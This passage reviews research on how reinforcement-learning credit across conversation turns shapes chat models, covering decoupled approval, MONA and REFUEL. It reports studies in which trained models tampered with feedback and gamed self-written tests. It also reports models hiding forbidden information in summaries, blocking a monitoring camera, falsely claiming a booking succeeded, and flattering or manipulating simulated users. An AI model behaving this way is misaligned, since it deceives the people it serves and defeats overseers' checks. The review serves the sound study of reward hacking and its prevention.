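*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) aims to remove the credit agents get for influencing their feedback. In its model, a supervisor's true approval of action a in state s is δ(s, a), but the agent receives δ(s, a) + c, where c is a distortion that depends on the state the action leads to. Even with γ = 0, a standard agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of approval and expected distortion. If the distortion is large enough, the true approval has little effect on that choice.

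Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy in the same state. The agent carries out the first, a, and asks the supervisor about the second, k. The update is

(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π_θ(k | s).

Since c depends on a and not on k, it acts as a baseline, and its contribution to the update averages to zero. The expected update is therefore the per-turn gradient for the true approval.

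Suppose flattering a user puts them in a good mood, so they add 0.3 to whatever rating they give next. Their undistorted ratings are 0.5 for flattery and 0.6 for a plain reply. Ordinary per-turn training compares 0.8 with 0.6 and gives an update of +0.05 at p = 0.5. With decoupled approval, the user receives one reply and rates another, and the good mood is equally likely whichever reply they rate. The average difference is therefore −0.1, the same as between the undistorted ratings, and the update is −0.025.

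Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The agent could distort the feedback by moving the two blocks in the room that recorded it. They trained a network on the true rewards to provide the approval signal.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL with discounted rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval with Q-learning, γ = 0 | 26% | 9.5 |
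| Decoupled approval with Q-learning, γ = 0 | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradient, γ = 0 | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradient, γ = 0 | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with feedback that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The myopic agents without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't seek them out. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate further, to 6% with the policy gradient. This matches the rate for the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering, so the remaining cases may be accidental. The averages come from only two training runs per method, but tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs, except with standard RL, where they varied by about 20%.

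The proof assumes that the distortion is the same whichever action the supervisor is asked about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, and give as an exception "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Such cases are common in chat, because a rater has to read a reply to judge it. If reading a flattering reply adds 0.3 to that reply's own rating, the distortion depends on k, and the decoupled update is +0.05 again. Decoupled approval can remove the credit a reply gets for putting the user in a good mood before they rate another reply, but not the credit it gets for being persuasive in itself.

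The method can still work when the distortion isn't a simple addition. In the previous section's bank example, suppose an oracle announces one probability of failure and the trainer scores another, drawn independently. The announcement still affects whether the bank fails, but the score no longer rewards an announcement for making failure more predictable. Training then settles at the accurate forecast, 2/3, instead of at certain failure.

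### Ratings that look ahead

Immediate ratings can also reflect later turns if the rater anticipates them. An annotator who knows that a program can't be fixed without its code may rate a request for the code above a confident guess. Per-turn training then teaches the model to ask, although no later rating enters the update. If annotators add a fraction w of the later ratings they expect to the rating of the first reply, the difference in credit between asking and guessing is −0.2 + 0.6w, so training favours asking when w exceeds 1/3. Here w acts like a discount factor of γ = w, except that a person decides which consequences count. For example, an annotator can reward a request for code because it will help the user, but not flattery that will only make the user easier to please. The training method in *MONA* (2025) optimises only the immediate reward and relies on this kind of foresight.

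A rater's forecast depends on which model they expect to write the later replies. Uesato and colleagues note that approval should reflect how the current policy will continue, whereas the approval in their experiments approximated an ideal continuation. Suppose the current model uses the code well only a third of the time, earning 0.9 when it does and 0.3 otherwise. Asking then earns an average second rating of 0.5 and a total of 0.9, which is no better than guessing. A rater who assumes an expert continuation would still credit asking with a second rating of 0.9.

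The effect is much stronger if the developer replaces the rater's judgement with a measured long-term outcome, such as how long the user stays or whether they return. Carroll and colleagues analyse a recommender that always chooses the item with the highest predicted long-term metric. The recommender never plans beyond the next item, but the developer repeatedly deploys it, measures the resulting metric and retrains the predictor on those data. This is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method that alternates between estimating the value of actions under the current policy and choosing the best ones. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges to the policy that maximises the long-term metric.

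The same argument applies when a developer trains a chat model on the outcome of a conversation as if it were the rating of a single reply. In a conversation with H turns, the first round of retraining can make the last reply optimal for the metric, the second can do the same for the reply before it, and after H rounds the whole conversation can be optimal. The update for each reply never includes the rating of another turn, but the model still learns any form of influence that raises the metric, including forms that no rater would have foreseen or approved.

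Carroll and colleagues warn that the argument is idealised. Long-term outcomes are hard to predict, users' behaviour changes for other reasons, and real recommenders also filter and reorder their selections. They do not say how much these factors weaken the effect in practice.

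## What have experiments with language models found?

Few experiments change only how much credit a reply gets for later turns. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), from a team at Google DeepMind, comes closest. Its method trains a policy per turn on ratings that account for a reply's expected later effects. The team designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high return through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps.

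### How MONA assigns credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a policy learns to pick the action with the highest sum of immediate and expected later rewards. Under MONA it learns to pick, in each context c, the reply y that maximises

r_I(c, y) + r_A(c, y).

Here r_I is the ordinary reward for the step. The approval reward r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the reply improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or a hand-written rule, but must make the estimate without seeing what the reply leads to. Rewards from later steps don't enter the update, so the team calls the optimisation myopic and equates it with γ = 0.

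To train a neural network this way, the team has the current policy play complete episodes, splits them into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs a standard policy-gradient update. Splitting the episodes has the same effect as putting a terminal flag after every reply. The contexts come from the current policy, so the expected update is the per-turn gradient for r_I + r_A.

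The team also proves a theorem about what such an agent has an incentive to control. It relies on a criterion that Tom Everitt and co-authors published in 2021. An agent has an incentive to control a variable exactly when its decision can affect, by way of that variable, a reward that counts toward the decision. Write s_i for the state that action a_i directly produces. In ordinary RL the action can affect every later reward r_j through the chain

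a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j,

so the agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the two rewards for step i count toward a_i. The agent has an incentive to control s_i and those two rewards, but not s_{i+1} or anything after it.

The theorem assumes that the approval depends on s_i and nothing later. It also treats each action as a separate decision, so it doesn't cover parameters shared across turns or selection among trained models. Because the agent still has an incentive to control the approval, MONA does nothing to stop a model from misleading its overseer about where a step will lead.

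### A model that writes the tests for its own code

The main language-model experiment has two steps. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a short Python problem and writes ten test cases for it. A frozen copy of the model scores each test, giving 1 point if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. This score doesn't measure whether the tests cover the problem. In the second step, the model writes a solution, and its reward is the fraction of its own tests that the solution passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. For typical answers this penalty was between 0.2 and 1.0. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

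The team trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. The model could already solve most such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. The team ran ten random seeds each of ordinary RL and MONA. Both methods used identical rewards and differed only in that ordinary RL also counted the code's reward toward the tests written before it.

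Ordinary RL reached a higher training reward than MONA, but its solutions did worse on high-quality tests that the model never saw. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Later it converged on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list, and its solutions improved throughout training.

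This is because a correct test earns full marks at the first step however often the model repeats it, so repetition does not lower the reward at that step. Any incentive to repeat a trivial test must therefore come from the context term. In the flattery example, the later gain had to outweigh an immediate loss of 0.1, but here there is almost no immediate loss. The length penalty also slightly favors returning the list unsorted, which saves eight characters, worth 0.016.

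The later reward rose because the first step had made it easier to earn, even though the code was worse. Leaving out the context term therefore improved the result by the standard the designers cared about. But MONA can't have taught the model to write varied tests, since neither reward was given for variety. The variety probably came from Gemini's earlier training, and MONA gave the model no reason to abandon it. When the team left out the bad-programmer prompt, ordinary RL still taught the model to exploit the tests, while MONA again taught it nothing new.

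The outcome was similar in a second two-step setting, where the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The model learned to hide forbidden information in its summary when it was trained with credit across both steps, but not with MONA.

Credit for later steps doesn't always produce a multi-step strategy. In another of the team's experiments, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary RL, which gave credit across the whole series, to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried this during training and earned more when they did, but ended up bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The team suspects the problem was the learning set-up, which was harder to get right with two models learning at once and much longer episodes.

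Outside researchers can't easily repeat the language-model experiments because the team calls parts of its training procedure proprietary. A replication would need details such as the critic, the discount and the episode boundaries, which matter a lot to credit across turns, as an earlier section showed.

### The gridworld

The code for the third environment, Camera Dropbox, is public. An agent moves on a grid, usually four by four, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box delivered, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can still deliver both boxes if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them.

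The intended behaviour earns a reward of a little less than 1. Blocking the camera and delivering both boxes earns at least 1.5, even if it takes all 50 steps. The true objective gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any other, so this hack scores 0 on it before step penalties.

The team computed the best policy under the true objective and used its expected future reward from each state as the approval. This imitates an overseer who knows the intended solution and can judge how much closer each move brings the agent to it. The team added random noise to these values to imitate worse overseers.

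It then varied the number of steps M over which the agent optimises its reward, from one step (MONA) to the full episode (ordinary RL). With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed a single box into the hole and never learned to block the camera. Agents with longer horizons learned to block it, and did so more often as M grew.

With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. This is unsurprising, since one more step lowers the reward by only 0.01 and the values of neighbouring positions often differ by no more than that, while the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.9. Even at high noise levels, the team found a horizon that worked well without any hacking. Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval.

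The team repeated the comparison with PPO and a small neural network. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, and MONA learned to deliver one box. When training began from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA unlearned this in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. The change in incentives was therefore enough to remove the hack, so MONA's success here can't be explained by the agent never having tried it.

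*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the public code, confirmed the contrast that the original PPO runs had found, and added mechanisms for learning the approval signal. This strengthens the evidence for the gridworld but provides little evidence about chat models, because the original approval signal came from the solution to the true objective, which the overseer of a conversation doesn't have.

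### What happens when approval depends on outcomes?

One way to obtain approval for a reply is to continue the task from it and measure the outcome. *MONA* tested a cautious version of this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. Because the copy never changed, the trained model couldn't learn to coordinate its summaries with its later decisions.

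The reward hacking came back because the model learned to word its summaries so that the frozen copy acted on the forbidden information. The approval had become the expected later reward under a fixed continuation, so the rating of the first reply already included credit for the second step. Training was therefore no longer myopic, even though the update multiplied each reply's gradient only by that reply's own reward.

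The team ranks ways of forming the approval roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Which later effects earn credit |
|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast of finishing the task personally | Those that the overseer can foresee and make use of |
| The overseer's forecast of how useful the step is if the model continues | Those that the overseer can foresee |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Those that the forecaster can foresee, including hacks the overseer would miss |
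| The overseer finishing the task in a simulator | Whatever the step leads the overseer to do |
| The model finishing the task in a simulator | Nearly all, apart from effects that the simulator leaves out |
| The real outcome | All, as in ordinary RL |

The first language-model experiments used the second row, and the test with the frozen copy is close to the fourth. The team expects the second row to be the right choice in many cases, but leaves mapping the whole range in a realistic setting to later work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* presents its learned approvals as a start on that mapping.

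Two of the team's proofs show the same tension. MONA finds the best policy for the reward r_I if the approval equals the later reward that the best policy would collect, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the later reward that the expert would collect. Both results show that myopic training can be competitive, but they define performance by the measured reward. If that reward is flawed, approval that accurately forecasts it brings the hack back, and in the gridworld it would teach the agent to block the camera. MONA is safer than ordinary RL only where the overseer's judgement differs from the measured reward in the right direction.

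The second proof amounts to one round of the policy iteration that Carroll and colleagues describe for recommender systems, so repeating that round with newly measured outcomes would bring credit assignment closer to that of ordinary RL.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

The team states that MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the model sees its test cases when it writes the solution, so it can simply list the expected outputs. In a chat, a reply that agrees with the user's mistaken belief can earn a high rating immediately. They argue that such hacks are easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise designers to make each step no longer than an overseer can judge accurately.

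A myopic update also doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. MONA removes only the incentive that RL would provide, so a model that acquired long-term aims from other training could still pursue them, just as models trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs.

Chance can have a similar effect, because a short-sighted choice is sometimes also the best long-term one. The team gives a three-step decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. An agent can likewise begin a long reward hack without planning it, if the set-up happens to score well immediately. The team thinks this is much less dangerous than a search for such hacks, but the possibility rules out a simple proof that myopic training prevents them.

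MONA also has a drawback. The overseer approves only plans that seem good in advance, so the model won't learn good strategies that surprise the overseer. In 2025 the team advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.

### What does it cost to leave out later turns?

Gao and colleagues compare REFUEL, which gives a reply credit for the whole rest of the conversation, with training on the last reply only.

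REFUEL doesn't need a critic, because it compares two replies to the same context. With Q(c, y) now standing for the expected score of the finished conversation, the method aims for a new policy that favours replies with a high Q:

π_new(y | c) = π_old(y | c) · exp(η · Q(c, y)) / Z(c).

The number η sets the step size, and Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(c) would require a sum over all possible replies. But it is the same for every reply to context c, so it cancels if we take logarithms and subtract the equation for a second reply y′:

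ln[ π_new(y | c) / π_old(y | c) ] − ln[ π_new(y′ | c) / π_old(y′ | c) ] = η · ( Q(c, y) − Q(c, y′) ).

The trainer doesn't know Q either, but can finish the conversation once from each reply. On average, the difference between the two final scores, R − R′, equals the difference in Q. REFUEL trains the model to make the left side match η · (R − R′) as closely as possible in squared error. The best squared-error prediction of a noisy number is its average, so with enough data the noise in individual conversations doesn't change what the model learns.

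In the flattery example, the scores average 1.4 after flattery and 1.2 after a plain reply. With η = 1, the log-odds of flattery rise by 0.2, so a model that flattered half the time would now flatter 55% of the time. Using each reply's own rating would instead lower the log-odds by 0.1, and the model would flatter 47.5% of the time.

The comparison is only fair if both continuations start from the same situation. Zhang proves that a paired comparison of this kind is unbiased if the trainer restores the same state before both replies and uses the same later policy, horizon, scoring and source of randomness for both. The trainer can restore the same state if the user is simulated and has no memory outside the transcript. Zhang also proves that if something hidden influenced both the action and the outcome, a record of the text, the action and the outcome may not be enough to tell even whether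 the action helped or hurt. Pooled chat logs can have this problem, for example when users have grown accustomed to different versions of a model.

Gao and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulating the user. A reward model scored each finished conversation. GPT-4 then compared the trained model with the original in 500 test conversations, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

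The comparison methods were direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair, and REBEL, an earlier single-turn method whose update formula REFUEL reuses. "Stored contexts" are conversation histories from the dataset, and "own contexts" are histories from the current model's conversations with the simulated user.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
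|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last reply, stored contexts and replies | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, last reply, stored contexts | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO, last reply, own contexts | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO, any reply with credit to the end, stored contexts | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL, last reply, stored contexts | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
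| REBEL, last reply, own contexts | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, any reply with credit to the end, stored contexts | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, any reply with credit to the end, own contexts | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

DPO on stored pairs, the simplest approach, made the model worse than the original from the second turn on. The last four rows use the same update formula, so comparing them shows the separate effects of the training contexts and of how far credit extends. Starting from REBEL on stored contexts, switching to the model's own contexts raises the average win rate by 2.7 points, extending credit to the end of the conversation also raises it by 2.7, and doing both raises it by 5.1.

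REFUEL does worse than several of the other methods at the first turn and better from the third turn on. We'd expect this pattern if it gives up some quality in the first reply to improve later ones. But with 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could explain many of the differences between neighbouring rows. The 2.4-point gain from REBEL on its own contexts to REFUEL is about as large as that error.

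These numbers also don't measure exactly how much worse per-turn training would do. The methods in the "last reply" rows don't train earlier replies, whereas per-turn training would train each reply on its own rating. REFUEL's lead therefore comes from both training earlier replies and crediting them for what follows. A cleaner comparison would train every reply in both cases and change only whether replies are credited for what follows.

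In a second set of tests, the user's questions came from existing datasets in a fixed order, so the model's replies couldn't change them. On the same dataset as before, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model, and REBEL trained on the last reply in its own contexts won 73.4%. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, the figures were 82.8% and 80.2%. REFUEL can't have done better by steering the user, so it must have done better either because its earlier answers were a better basis for its later ones or because it had trained on more turns.

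Crediting replies for later turns did not help on its own in these tests. With stored contexts and credit through the end of the conversation, REBEL's win rate on the first dataset was 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for training on the last reply alone. A method with a different update formula fell to 33.3% in the same set-up, so a single failed run probably doesn't explain the result. Where the contexts came from mattered more here than whether replies got credit for later turns.

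### Manipulation of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. The implications for credit across turns depend on how the study turned ratings into training examples.

In each round, the current model held conversations with simulated users, one for each of many opening situations. Another language model rated every reply on a scale from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The trainer combined these ratings into one score per conversation, then labeled the top sixteenth of the conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad. Every reply in a selected conversation, together with the history before it, got that conversation's label. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO),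 which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, updated the model on these labels.

Here a reply's label depends on the ratings of all the turns, so this is not per-turn training, and the first reply gets credit for the second. In the flattery example, flattery would get the good labels, although users rate it lower than a plain reply.

The study describes the conversation score in one place as the sum of the ratings and in another as their average. The difference matters because users could leave some of the two-turn conversations early, and a sum of positive ratings, unlike an average, favours longer conversations.

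Most of the study's findings don't involve credit across turns. Two of its four environments had single-turn conversations. In one, users described a problem such as gambling, and the model learned to encourage the behaviour. In the other, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with them strongly, however extreme their views. With only one turn, the conversation score is the rating of that reply, so per-turn training would use the same labels.

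The study's best-known result comes from the environment about personal problems. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and treated the others normally. Per-turn training does not prevent this, because the model receives the reward for exploiting a user within the same turn.

The two-turn environments are harder to interpret. In one, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim success, which earned a good rating immediately. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the trained model learned to discourage users from booking. Discouraging them might have avoided a bad rating later, but it might also have pleased them immediately.

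Later credit was most likely to matter in the environment where users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they could rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this link between harmful actions and later ratings is unrealistic. They also didn't run a version in which each reply was labelled by its own rating, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the manipulation came from the second turn.

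In another variation, both types of user had identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote later. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who would reward it and in 20% with the others. This difference doesn't require credit across turns either, because a model trained per turn can learn to adapt its second reply to what the user has just written.

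Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they concluded that their method didn't optimise well enough over several steps. The result is therefore weak evidence that assigning credit over more steps is harmless, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves.
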